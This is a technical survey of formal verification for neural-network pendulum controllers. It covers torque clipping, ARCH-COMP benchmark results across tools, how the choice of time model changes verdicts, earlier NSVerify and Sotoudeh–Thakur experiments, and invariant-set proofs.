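Replacing the equations of motion with a learned ReLU network, as in LSNC-ReLU, removes their clips and sines. But a proof about the network carries over to the real equations only if there is a bound ε on the approximation error that holds for every state and torque in the region. The average error on test data is not enough. The description of LSNC-ReLU gives no value for ε. The competition can compare tools without it, but someone who wanted to fly the quadrotor would need it.

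If the learned plant's error is bounded, the proof must account for that bound. For example, if the learned plant's speed is always within 0.02 rad/s of the true speed, proving that the learned speed is below −0.02 rad/s also proves the one-step requirement ω′ < 0. Over several steps, the verifier must add the possible error at every step, because each error changes the next step's starting state.

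The pendulum's dynamics do not have to be learned, because their only smooth nonlinear term is the sine. A designer can build a ReLU network by hand that joins points on the sine curve with straight lines. With points 0.1 rad apart, the lines are never more than 0.00125 from the curve, so the error in the new speed is below 0.001 rad/s per step. About 60 ReLUs cover the full circle, and two more reproduce each clip exactly. This small error has a provable bound and is much easier to handle than the error of a trained network.

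### Deleting the clip

The simplest substitute is to verify the network and the plant without any torque limit. This can produce a proof of something false. Take the controller N(θ, ω) = −20θ − 4ω again, with θ between 0.17 and 0.2 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1. The network asks for a torque between −4.4 and −3 N m, but the motor can apply only −2. After one step, the results are:

| | With the clip | Without the clip |
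|---|---|---|
| Torque (N m) | −2 | −4.4 to −3 |
| New speed ω′ (rad/s) | −0.273 to −0.051 | −0.491 to −0.343 |

Suppose the rod must move back towards upright at 0.3 rad/s or faster, so ω′ ≤ −0.3. A sound verifier can prove this for the whole box if the model omits the clip, but with the real motor the requirement fails from every start in the box. The proof is correct for a motor strong enough to deliver 4.4 N m.

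Over a longer run, the same error can cause a verifier to miss a fall. If the rod starts at rest at 0.5 rad, the controller outputs a torque of −10 N m. Without the clip, the rod leans about 0.05 rad after ten steps. With the clip, the motor's torque is too weak to overcome gravity, and after ten steps the rod leans 0.72 rad and is still falling.

Deleting the clip is sound if the torque never reaches its limits. To show this, the designer chooses a region R and proves two things:

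1. The network's output stays between −2 and 2 for every state in R.
2. Without the clip, every run from the starting region stays in R for the required number of steps.

A proof about the unclipped loop can justify removing the clip without circular reasoning, because the argument works one step at a time. As long as the state is in R, the clip changes nothing, so the clipped and unclipped loops move to the same next state. By the second proof, that state is also in R, so the same argument applies to the next step.

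For the controller −20θ − 4ω, R can be the box with θ between −0.06 and 0.06 and ω between −0.2 and 0.2, where the output just reaches ±2 at two corners. Runs that start within 0.01 rad of upright, at no more than 0.01 rad/s, stay well inside R, so the designer can delete the clip for those runs. The first proof fails for the starting box between 0.17 and 0.2 rad.

Every starting state in that box saturates the motor, so a file for the first step can replace both the network and the clip with the constant −2. The verifier then obtains the correct range for ω′, from −0.273 to −0.051, without supporting the Clip operator.

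## What does the competition benchmark ask, and how have verifiers done on it?

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify systems evolving in continuous time. Since 2019 it has had a category for plants with neural-network controllers, which complements VNN-COMP, the competition for networks in isolation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a friendly competition meant to show what the tools can do, not to rank them. Single Pendulum, with two state variables, is the smallest of the 12 benchmarks.

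### The pendulum and the requirement

The pendulum is a ball of mass m on a massless beam of length L. If T is the torque and c the friction coefficient, the angular velocity changes at the rate

dω/dt = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cω)/(mL²).

The benchmark sets m = L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0, without units, so this becomes

dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The controller has two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons. It learned by imitating an existing controller. It reads the angle and speed every 0.05 seconds, and the torque then stays constant until the next reading, an arrangement that engineers call sample-and-hold. The requirement is that

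for every start with 1 ≤ θ ≤ 1.175 and 0 ≤ ω ≤ 0.2, and every time t from 0.5 to 1 second, 0 ≤ θ(t) ≤ 1.

The rod starts between 57° and 67° from upright, either at rest or falling. It has half a second, or ten control steps, to come back to within 57°. For the next half second, it must stay on the same side of upright without falling past 57° again. This requirement is weaker than balancing the rod. A controller can meet it by holding the rod at about 29°, or by letting it swing through upright just after the first second.

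The benchmark's pendulum is also less unstable than Gymnasium's. Near the top, with the motor off, its lean grows by about 7 per cent in each control step, or fourfold over the whole second. In Gymnasium's version, the lean grows by about 21 per cent per step, or 48-fold over 20 steps. An error in a computed bound grows in much the same way, so a verifier can use looser bounds on the benchmark.

### A motor without a limit

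Neither the equation nor the controller includes clipping, and JuliaReach's code passes the network's output to the plant as the torque, unclipped. The benchmark therefore tests how a verifier handles a small ReLU network, a sine and the feedback between them, and a tool that does not support the Clip operator is at no disadvantage.

Whether the requirement can be met depends on this missing limit. From the worst corner of the starting region, θ = 1.175 and ω = 0.2, it takes a constant torque of about −0.5 to bring the rod back to 1 rad in half a second. In magnitude, that is twice the largest torque gravity can exert on this rod, 0.25 when the rod is horizontal. With a weaker motor, no controller could meet the requirement.

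Gymnasium's motor is much weaker than this. It delivers at most 0.4 times the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal rod, and the same proportion in the benchmark would give a limit of 0.1. A motor with that limit could not hold the rod still at 1 rad, where gravity exerts a torque of 0.21. Adding such a limit to the benchmark would also require moving the starting region closer to upright.

Two other benchmarks in the category limit their controls with a smooth function. In the navigation task, the networks end in a tanh, which keeps the robot's controls within the required range of −1 to 1. The spacecraft-docking controller was trained with what Sasaki and colleagues call "soft tanh clipping" instead of hard clipping.

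### True from 1.175, false from 1.2

The starting angle is probably limited to 1.175 because the requirement fails if the rod may start at 1.2. JuliaReach publishes a verification scenario with θ between 1 and 1.175 and a falsification scenario with θ between 1 and 1.2. The speeds, the controller and the rest of the requirement are the same in both.

To prove safety, JuliaReach splits the starting region into 12 boxes, using three ranges of angle and four of speed. The boxes get smaller towards the corner with the largest angle and speed. From each box, it computes a chain of flowpipes and checks that none after half a second touches the unsafe angles, below 0 or above 1 rad. JuliaReach's plot magnifies a window only 0.02 rad high around 1 rad at half a second, which suggests the margin there is small.

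Falsifying the specification takes only one unsafe run, so JuliaReach starts from the single point θ = 1.2, ω = 0.2 and stops after 11 control steps. An ordinary simulation from this point would be strong evidence of a violation but not proof, because the simulator rounds numbers and approximates the motion. JuliaReach instead encloses the true run in flowpipes, as it does when proving safety. A flowpipe proves a violation only if it lies entirely within the unsafe angles, since otherwise the true run could be in the safe part. The flowpipe from 0.5 to 0.509 seconds lies entirely above the 1 rad limit, so the violation is certain for the mathematical model.

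On the computer used to generate JuliaReach's page, the proof took 8 seconds and the falsification took 0.3 seconds. CORA, another reachability tool, uses a similar two-stage method. It first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA encloses that run to confirm the violation.

### Results by tool and year

Since 2023 the organisers have run every tool on the same server, so times from earlier years, or from a tool's own web page, are not directly comparable with recent ones. The list of entrants has changed almost every year. The 2024 entrants were CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and two newcomers, CROWN-Reach and GoTube (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). GoTube gives a statistical guarantee that its computed tube contains all the runs, with a confidence that the user chooses, so a "verified" result from GoTube is weaker than a proof.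 GoTube left and immrax joined in 2025, and NNV did not take part in 2026.

The pendulum's definition and the hardware were the same in 2025 and 2026. The table combines the results of Sasaki and colleagues with those in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN for the network, Taylor models for the plant | Verified, 0.63 s | Verified, 0.65 s |
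| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Verified, 3.8 s | Verified, 4.1 s |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant | Verified, 11.1 s | Verified, 4.1 s |
| NNV | Star sets | Verified, 99.5 s | Did not compete |
| immrax | Intervals and polytopes, with CROWN for the network | Falsified, 0.005 s | Falsified, 0.028 s |

Four tools with different methods and separately written code proved the requirement, so a shared programming error is unlikely. The tools are not fully independent, though, because NNV relies on CORA for nonlinear plants.

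NNV's running time comes mostly from splitting the starting region into 1,400 boxes (35 × 40), whereas JuliaReach needed 12. This is consistent with Sidrane and colleagues' experiment on a similar pendulum, where NNV ran without splitting and failed.

JuliaReach's improvement between 2025 and 2026 came from software engineering. Its developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries, partly because recent changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Some of the gain may therefore only restore lost speed. Sasaki and colleagues describe the returning tools' verdicts as essentially unchanged across all 12 benchmarks.

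The times also don't include the work of finding good settings. JuliaReach's developers chose the 12 boxes and an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for this problem, and CORA's team tuned its parameters for every benchmark. Someone with a new pendulum controller would have to repeat that tuning, which could take far longer than the four seconds in the table.

### Why immrax reached the opposite verdict

The version of immrax in the competition cannot represent sample-and-hold. It models continuous feedback, in which the network reads the state and updates the torque at every instant. With continuous feedback, a simulation from the corner θ = 1.175, ω = 0.2 still has θ above 1 rad after half a second, so the requirement fails.

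The 2025 report attributes the disagreement to the different abstraction and treats neither verdict as a mistake. The 2026 report repeats that continuous feedback can lead to different outcomes, "most visibly on Single Pendulum and Attitude Control". Attitude Control, a benchmark about turning a rigid body in space, is a less clear example because the difference there may come partly from the labels. In both years, the results table marks immrax's verdict on it as falsified, while the accompanying text says that immrax verified it. The benchmark's description is also confusing, since it requires the body to avoid an unsafe region and then says the aim is to show that this specification does not hold.

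The difference in assumptions also matters on benchmarks where immrax and the other tools get the same result. On the cruise-control benchmark, immrax's proof applies to a car whose controller reacts continuously, while the other tools' results apply to one whose controller reacts every 0.1 seconds, so immrax's proof does not confirm them.

### One requirement, several models of time

A third model of time gives another negative verdict. The competition reports also define a discrete version of each benchmark, using forward Euler steps:

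θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + 0.05 ωₖ

ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + 0.05 (2 sin θₖ + 8Tₖ)

The reports describe an analogous requirement for the discrete version, with θ between 0 and 1 from step 10 to step 20. But in *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) list the pendulum among the benchmarks whose discrete version violates its requirement. They checked this by sampling starting states and looking for runs that enter the unsafe region.

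| Largest starting angle | Model of time | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.175 | Continuous motion, torque held for 0.05 s | Holds | Proofs by four tools |
| 1.2 | Continuous motion, torque held for 0.05 s | Fails | One run, enclosed by JuliaReach |
| 1.175 | Continuous motion, torque always changing | Fails | One simulated run, from immrax |
| 1.175 | Forward Euler steps of 0.05 s | Fails | Sampled runs |

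A simple linear controller behaves in the same way. Take T = −0.5θ − 0.4ω and start the rod at θ = 1.175, ω = 0.2. The angle after half a second depends on the model of time:

| Model of time | Angle after 0.5 s (rad) |
|---|---|
| Continuous motion, torque held for 0.05 s | 0.994 |
| Continuous motion, torque always changing | 1.008 |
| Forward Euler steps | 1.013 |
| Gymnasium's steps | 0.976 |

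The term −0.4ω acts as a brake once the rod is moving back towards upright. With sample-and-hold, the controller uses a speed measured up to 0.05 seconds earlier, when the rod was returning more slowly, so it brakes less and the rod gets further towards upright. Continuous feedback removes this delay, so the controller brakes more and the rod returns later. The competition's network may differ from this controller in detail, but any controller that brakes similarly would show the same tendency.

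The forward Euler error comes from the first equation, which updates the angle using the speed at the start of the step. While the rod is accelerating towards upright, that speed is too low, so the computed rod lags behind the real one. Gymnasium's code uses the new speed, so it errs in the other direction. Both methods use the same physics and the same step of 0.05 seconds, but their angles differ by 0.037 rad after ten steps, which is more than the 0.025 rad difference between the starting angle that passes and the one that fails.

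A verdict on this benchmark therefore depends on both the requirement and the model of time. Anyone verifying a real pendulum should use the model that matches the motor's computer, normally sample-and-hold, and leave enough margin that the verdict doesn't depend on a few hundredths of a radian.

Two versions of TORA, a benchmark about a cart on a spring, are affected as well as the pendulum. Both have a control step of 0.5 seconds. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified both in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues list both as false in the Euler version.

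The competition has no standard file format that would prevent such mismatches. The organisers distribute plants as MATLAB functions or similar code, networks in ONNX and other formats, and specifications as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a format like VNN-LIB for closed loops, or a single file that also specifies the control period and how the controller connects to the plant. A tool that supports only continuous feedback could then reject a sample-and-hold problem instead of solving a different one.

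### The discrete-time comparison of 2026

*Closing the Loop* introduces the verifier CLIPPER, whose name is an acronym unrelated to the clip operation. CLIPPER treats the closed loop as one graph containing a copy of the controller and plant for each step. Like OvertPoly, the tool based on Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues' *Polyhedral Enclosures*, it encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between piecewise-linear surfaces on a grid. OvertPoly passes these surfaces to a mixed-integer solver. CLIPPER instead replaces them with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound over a whole box, so it can propagate bounds through the plant and network together on a graphics processor.

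If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the starting region, the state at a later step or the input range of a neuron. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, splitting a later state made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting region did. CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the competition's benchmarks because, according to Akinwande and colleagues, most of the looseness came from the plant. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons could switch on or off in the first pass. With controllers this small, better bounds on the sine may help a verifier more than better bounds on the ReLUs.

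The comparison covers 12 instances from nine of the competition's benchmarks, all in the forward Euler version. The verifiers compared include CORA, immrax, CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which is built on Sidrane and colleagues' OVERT. The table shows the pendulum row next to the row for the unicycle, a car model with four state variables and 50 control steps.

| Tool | Single Pendulum (s) | Unicycle (s) | Instances solved, of 12 |
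|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 0.2 | 79.1 | 10 |
| CORA | 0.7 | 13.3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3.8 | Inconclusive | 7 |
| OVERTVerify | 0.7 | 16,348 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | 1.1 | 3,941 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1.1 | Inconclusive | 4 |

The pendulum times measure how long each tool took to compute its reachable sets for the 20 steps. The requirement is false in this version, so it cannot be proved, and Akinwande and colleagues count computing the sets as solving the instance. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the eight instances where it holds.

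Run times on the pendulum also do little to distinguish the tools. All six finish within four seconds, and OVERTVerify is faster than its successor OvertPoly, although OvertPoly is four times as fast as OVERTVerify on the unicycle. A developer who tested only on the pendulum could easily pick the slower of the two for a larger problem.

This comparison measures how well each tool handles Euler steps, which most of them were not mainly built for, so some of the other tools' failures need careful reading. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced its treatment of continuous motion with the Euler step. The modified program was inconclusive on the cruise-control benchmark, which the original verified in 2.9 seconds in the 2026 competition. CORA has a discrete mode, and the team checked its settings against those its developers use in the competition, but it failed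 on Attitude Control, which it had verified in 5.2 seconds in continuous time. The team also used its own workstation, so its times are not comparable with those from the competition server.

*Closing the Loop* does contain one controller with a hard limit, in a separate experiment on emergency braking. A network reads an image of the road and outputs a braking command, which its last layer clamps to the range from 0 to 1. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER shows that some of these cells are safe without analyzing the network. The command can never fall below 0, so the car loses at least the speed that drag removes at each step. If drag alone would stop the car in time, the cell is safe whatever the network outputs. The four-step guarantee for the Gymnasium pendulum used the torque limit in the same way.

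### What more state variables cost

The competition's Double Pendulum hangs a second link on the first and gives each its own motor. The state then has four variables, two angles and two speeds. All four start between 1 and 1.3, and for the first of two controllers they must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The control step is 0.05 seconds, as for the single pendulum. The 2026 results were:

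| Tool | Single Pendulum | Double Pendulum, first controller |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | Verified, 0.65 s | Verified, 67 s |
| JuliaReach | Verified, 4.1 s | Verified, 825 s |
| CORA | Verified, 4.1 s | Unknown, 5.6 s |

The two successful tools took about 100 and 200 times as long on the double pendulum as on the single pendulum. JuliaReach split the starting region into 72 boxes instead of 12, which accounts for a factor of six. Its time per box also rose from about 0.3 to 11 seconds, because the equations of the double pendulum are much longer and each link's motion affects the other's. CROWN-Reach used 225 boxes. The double pendulum's starting region is also wider in every variable, so the increase is not due to the extra dimensions alone.

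Finding a violation still takes little computing time. The second controller has a stricter requirement, that all four variables stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and it fails when started from the corner where all four equal 1.3. JuliaReach certified this violation in 0.4 seconds of computing time.

The number of control steps also matters. CartPole, a pendulum on a moving cart, also has four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers 8 to 10 seconds, or steps 400 to 500. In 2026, no tool proved this requirement for the full starting region. CORA proved it in 227 seconds for a region with each side shrunk to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the bounds too loose for most of the tools.

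## What have experiments on torque-limited pendulums proved?

The competition pendulum has no torque limit, but the pendulums in two earlier studies had one. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, checked the Gym pendulum for up to eight control steps, or 0.4 seconds. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur followed a controller with clipped torque until it broke its requirement at step 51. Both studies' methods can represent the clipping exactly but simplify gravity, so their proofs do not directly apply to the pendulum's real equations of motion.

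### Earlier queries about a pole on a cart

Researchers first asked such questions about a related system, a pole balanced on a cart that moves along a rail. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues studied a controller that had to bring the cart to a certain part of the rail without dropping the pole. All the network's neurons, including the last one, were sigmoids, so the force stayed within a fixed range without clipping.

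Scheibler and colleagues unrolled the loop in steps of 20 milliseconds and passed it to iSAT3, a solver that accepts sines and exponentials and narrows the possible values by interval arithmetic. Each step added more than 400 constraints, and the solver got no further than three steps within 15 minutes. They then gave it built-in functions for the network's output and the cart's next state, so that it no longer had to track every intermediate value. With these it handled 500 steps, or ten simulated seconds, in 75 seconds for a simple property, though it needed 1,024-bit numbers to keep rounding errors from widening the intervals too far. For a harder property, the longest run they report is ten steps. They give neither the regions nor the verdicts, so the timings don't show whether the controller was safe.

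Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, stated their regions in full but did not model the cart's motion. Their network scores two possible actions, a push of 10 N to the left or to the right, so there is no torque or force to clip. One requirement was that pushing right score at least 100 more than pushing left whenever the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right and the cart is near the middle of the track and almost still. The solver Gurobi proved this and two other requirements and refuted a fourth, each in under a second. In the counterexample, the cart is near the left end of the track and moving left, and the network still pushes left. The three proofs are open-loop, so they do not show that the pole stays up.

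### The Gym pendulum in 2018

A year later, Lomuscio and Maganti worked with Akintunde and Pirovano to include the plant in the analysis. Their tool, NSVerify, takes a controller, a plant, a starting region, a region of unwanted states and a number of steps. It unrolls the loop into a mixed-integer program, and Gurobi searches for a run that ends in the unwanted region. If no such run exists, the requirement holds for the encoded system.

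Akintunde and colleagues use Pendulum-v0, the older version of the Gym task, as the plant, with the usual constants and a control step of 0.05 seconds. They write the torque as max(min(a, 2), −2), where a is the network's output. A mixed-integer program can represent max and min exactly, so the clipping requires no approximation.

Their equations omit the speed clip, and the limits of ±8 rad/s only define which states the pendulum can have. This makes no difference in their experiments, because even full outward torque for all eight steps would bring the rod to only about 4.5 rad/s. It could matter in a longer run. If the limits entered the program as constraints, the solver would discard any run that exceeded 8 rad/s, whereas the simulator would cut the speed to 8 and continue. The solver could therefore miss a fall in such a run.

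The sine is a larger problem. Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate sin θ and cos θ and put these into the program. The equations of motion do not contain cos θ, so they probably needed it for the controller, which takes cos θ and sin θ as inputs in Gym. They note that such networks can be as accurate as the user wants, but do not report how accurate theirs were.

The runs they print give some idea. They contain three control steps, and putting the same states and torques into the exact equation gives slightly different speeds:

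| Angle and speed before the step | Torque (N m) | New speed, as printed (rad/s) | New speed, exact equation (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.049, −0.165 | −0.018 | −0.200 | −0.204 |
| 0.049, 0.115 | −1.54 | −0.075 | −0.079 |
| 0.045, −0.075 | −0.93 | −0.176 | −0.181 |

Each printed speed is 0.004 or 0.005 rad/s too high, which is more than rounding can explain. A sine network whose output is about 0.006 too high at these angles would account for the difference. If the torques stayed the same, that error would shift the angle by about 0.01 rad over eight steps, although a working controller would correct part of the shift. When the rod leans right, the error pushes it away from upright, which makes it harder to prove that the rod returns. At other angles the error could have the opposite effect. Without a bound on the error, the proofs apply only to the approximate pendulum.

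### What NSVerify found

In the one-step experiments, the rod started out leaning to one side and falling further at 0.10 to 0.18 rad/s. NSVerify checked whether its speed could reach 0.20 rad/s in the same direction after one control step. It proved that this could not happen when the rod leaned right, but when it leaned left, it found the counterexample in the first row of the table. Each query took about 50 milliseconds.

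The counterexample's angle, −0.049, lies outside Akintunde and colleagues' printed starting region of −π/8 to −π/16, or about −0.39 to −0.20. Since −0.049 is −π/64, one of the printed limits is probably a misprint. The fault is small, because the controller applied −0.018 N m and a torque of just over +0.01 N m would have been enough to keep the speed below 0.20 rad/s. Akintunde and colleagues call it a possible bug, or at least a state in which the controller does not act optimally, and suggest using such cases as extra training examples.

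For longer runs, the rod started with θ between 0 and π/64 (0.049 rad) and ω between 0 and 0.3 rad/s. The query was whether the angle could still be at least ε after n steps, for four values of ε. The table gives Gurobi's running time in seconds for some of the run lengths:

| Steps | ε = π/70 (0.045) | ε = π/100 (0.031) | ε = π/200 (0.016) | ε = π/500 (0.006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
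| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| 8 | 77 | 83 | 150 | 100 |

For each ε, NSVerify proved that the angle was below ε once the controller had enough steps, and smaller values of ε needed more steps. When there were too few steps, it returned a run in which the rod was still too far to the right. The second and third rows of the earlier table show one of these runs, for two steps and ε = π/100. The controller pushes the rod in the correct direction throughout that run, but two steps are too few to bring the angle below ε.

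The torque limit makes some of these queries impossible for any network to pass. From the worst start, 0.049 rad and 0.3 rad/s, full torque brings the rod to 0.051 rad after one step, 0.040 after two and 0.015 after three. The impossible queries are therefore all the one-step queries, the two-step queries for the three smallest values of ε, and the three-step query for the smallest.

The clip probably also limits the trained controller's torque in some runs. The controller's torque rises from 0.93 to 1.54 N m as the speed rises from −0.075 to 0.115 rad/s at nearly the same angle. At that rate, it would reach the 2 N m limit at about 0.26 rad/s, which is inside the starting region.

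The requirement is weaker than balancing because it limits the angle only on the right. A rod that has swung past upright and is falling to the left also has an angle below ε. A controller that always outputs −2 would pass every query for four or more steps, even though it lets the rod fall.

Akintunde and colleagues stopped at eight steps. Between five and eight steps, the running time grew by a factor of between 9 and 33, depending on ε. At those rates, checking 20 steps, or one second of the pendulum's motion, would take between a week and almost four years. Each step adds 246 variables that must be 0 or 1, so an eight-step program has almost 2,000. The encoding also uses a single large constant M for all the neurons, which gives the solver looser relaxations than separate bounds for each neuron would.

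### A clipped controller over 51 steps

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided both the sine and the long list of on-off choices. They took their pendulum model from Zhu and colleagues, where the next state is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the current state and the control. The network outputs an angular acceleration instead of a torque. They replaced the network's tanh functions with the hard tanh, min(max(x, −1), 1), which is the same as clip(x, −1, 1).

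The controller and the plant are then both piecewise linear, and the state has only two variables. Each step divides the current set of states into polygons on which the network has a single linear formula, then applies the plant to each polygon's corners. The result is the exact reachable set, except that rounding errors move the corners slightly.

The rod's angle and angular velocity both started between −0.35 and 0.35 and had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. An angle of 0.5 rad is about 29°, so this is much stricter than the requirement in the paper's overview that the rod not dip below the horizontal.

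Sotoudeh and Thakur also used the control limits to reduce the work. Before the analysis, they removed every state from which all permitted accelerations would bring the rod back into the starting region after one step. This is sound because a run from a removed state either reaches a state they kept or stays inside the starting region. Without a limit on the acceleration, they could not have ruled out any state this way.

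The analysis found no violation in the first 50 steps and a counterexample at step 51, after about 30 minutes. Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, checked only two steps in an hour. It needed a new query for each number of steps and repeated the work on earlier steps, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method continued from the last set of polygons. The advantage was smaller on two other systems, where neither method found a violation within an hour. Their method checked 25 steps of a quadcopter model and 13 steps of a satellite model, while Reluplex checked six and four.

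If they had chosen a limit of 50 steps, they would have correctly proved a requirement that fails one step later. The counterexample applies only to the affine pendulum, and if that model replaces sin θ with θ, as is usual, it overstates gravity by about 4 per cent at 0.5 rad. If the network was trained with tanh, the original controller may not have this fault.

### Repairing a network after a failure

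Sotoudeh and Thakur also present a method for patching a network by changing a few of its weights to correct its behaviour over a whole region of inputs. They applied it to an ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance network, to remove turning advice that looked wrong, but not to the pendulum controller.

The user lists regions of inputs and the output wanted in each. The method then gives every neuron two copies of its weights. One copy determines whether the neuron is on, and the other computes the value it passes to the next layer. Changing only the second copy doesn't change the division into polygons, and the output on each polygon remains linear. If the outputs at a polygon's corners are correct, the outputs inside it are too.

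The program changes one weight at a time. Each corner allows an interval of changes to that weight, and the program applies the change that lies in the most intervals before moving on to another weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur changed only five weights and raised the share of satisfied conditions from 99.6 to 99.994 per cent in one test and from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent in another. Neither network fully met its specification afterwards. In the second test, the patch also introduced a small region of unwanted advice at higher aircraft speeds, outside the slice of inputs it was meant to correct.

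Using this method on the pendulum would require more information than the counterexample provides. A 51-step run contains 51 control values, any of which might be the one to change. The designer would have to decide which outputs were wrong, patch them, and repeat the whole analysis, because changing the output at one state alters every run that passes through it.

### Later studies and the missing benchmark

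Later papers have kept Gym's torque limit but mostly studied other questions. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) trains controllers on the Gym equations with both clips. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) examines whether recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps, bring the rod upright, with no limit on the number of steps. Its definitions of upright range from within about 32° of vertical to within about 8°.

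Other researchers have given the controller images instead of the two state variables. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes reachable sets for a Gym pendulum whose controller takes colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels as input. As usual, the bounds become looser over longer runs. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a learned model generates the images from the state, and the verifier bounds this model and the controller together. The paper compares four ways of computing the bounds, including CROWN and star sets.

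Nobody who published a pendulum benchmark, in VNN-COMP or elsewhere, appears to have said that they removed or rewrote a clip or that their tools could not support it. This is weak evidence that nobody has made such a change, because authors may record it only in the benchmark's code. They can also leave out problems that their tool does not support. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, tested the tool in *Polyhedral Enclosures* only on benchmarks with ReLU networks. In the clearest documented substitution on a pendulum, Sotoudeh and Thakur instead introduced a clip, using it to replace tanh and make the network piecewise linear.

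### How the experiments compare

| Study | System | Limit on the control | Treatment of gravity | Longest run checked | Why it ended there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheibler and colleagues | Cart and pole | Sigmoid output | Sines and cosines, bounded by intervals | 500 steps, simple property | Longest run reported |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | Cart and pole, network only | Two fixed forces | None | No plant steps | Open-loop queries only |
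| Akintunde and colleagues | Gym pendulum | Clip at ±2 N m | Trained network, error unknown | 8 steps | Longest run reported, with times rising steeply |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Affine pendulum | Clip at ±1 | Affine | 51 steps | Counterexample |

In both pendulum studies, the sine in the dynamics was a bigger obstacle than clipping the torque, because neither method could represent a sine. Clipping accounts for few of the 246 binary variables that NSVerify uses at each step, and in Sotoudeh and Thakur's method it only adds straight cuts to a set that the ReLUs already divide.

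The two studies also tested the torque limit only lightly. Akintunde and colleagues' starting region for the longer runs covers about 0.015 per cent of the Gym pendulum's possible states. It ends at 0.049 rad, well below the 0.41 rad at which the motor can no longer hold the rod still. Sotoudeh and Thakur's region is about 30 times as large in the same units, but their pendulum has a different motor, so the two regions are not equally difficult.

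Tools have improved much since then. By 2021, Sidrane and colleagues could prove a 25-step requirement using sound bounds on the sine. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that some tools returning to the yearly closed-loop competition were up to ten times faster in 2024 than the year before. Researchers also train controllers with verification in mind. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) gradually lengthens the number of steps over which the controller must be provably safe, until the proof covers a whole training episode.

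CLIPPER already handles 20 steps of the competition pendulum, and a torque limit would add only two ReLUs per step. A current tool could probably therefore repeat the 2018 experiment over a full second, using a sound bound on the sine instead of the trained network. A harder test would start the rod near 0.41 rad, where the controller must use nearly all of the motor's torque.

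## Can safety be proved for all time instead of a fixed number of steps?

An hour of balancing takes 72,000 control steps, far more than any verifier can unroll. A designer can still prove safety for all time by finding a region R that the pendulum never leaves. If g is one step of the closed loop, the condition is

for every x in R, g(x) is in R.

A region with this property is called an invariant set. If R contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the pendulum starts in R and stays there at every later step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The verifier checks only one step, so the query contains one copy of the network and one of the plant, and errors cannot build up from step to step.

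Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, split the proof into two conditions: every state in a region R satisfies the safety constraint, and every state in R maps to a state in R. They call these conditions necessary and sufficient, which is true for the largest safe region but not for every smaller one. For example, a region containing only one safe state fails the second condition if that state maps to a different safe state. A failed check on one region therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, and the designer may only need a different region.

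### Two invariant sets for the clipped pendulum

Take the Gymnasium pendulum with the controller N(θ, ω) = −20θ − 4ω, and let R be the box with θ between −0.05 and 0.05 and ω between −0.2 and 0.2. The controller's output stays within ±1.8 N m there, so the motor never saturates, and one step gives

ω′ = 0.4ω − 3θ + 0.75 sin θ, θ′ = θ + 0.05 ω′.

The largest ω′ on the box is 0.193, at θ = −0.05 and ω = 0.2, and the largest θ′ is 0.0484, at the corner where both variables are positive. The smallest values are the negatives of these. Every next state is therefore inside the box, so a rod that starts there stays within 0.05 rad of upright forever. The verifier still needs reasonably tight bounds for the one step it checks. If it bounds the torque separately from the state, it can show only that ω′ is at most 0.51, and the proof fails.

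Making the box larger soon stops working. Suppose the box reaches to a in angle and b in speed. At the corner where θ = a and ω = b, the rod is leaning as far as the box allows and moving outwards as fast as the box allows. To stay inside, it has to stop moving outwards within one step. The motor can take at most 0.3 rad/s off the speed in that time, and gravity adds 0.75 sin a, so

b + 0.75 sin a ≤ 0.3.

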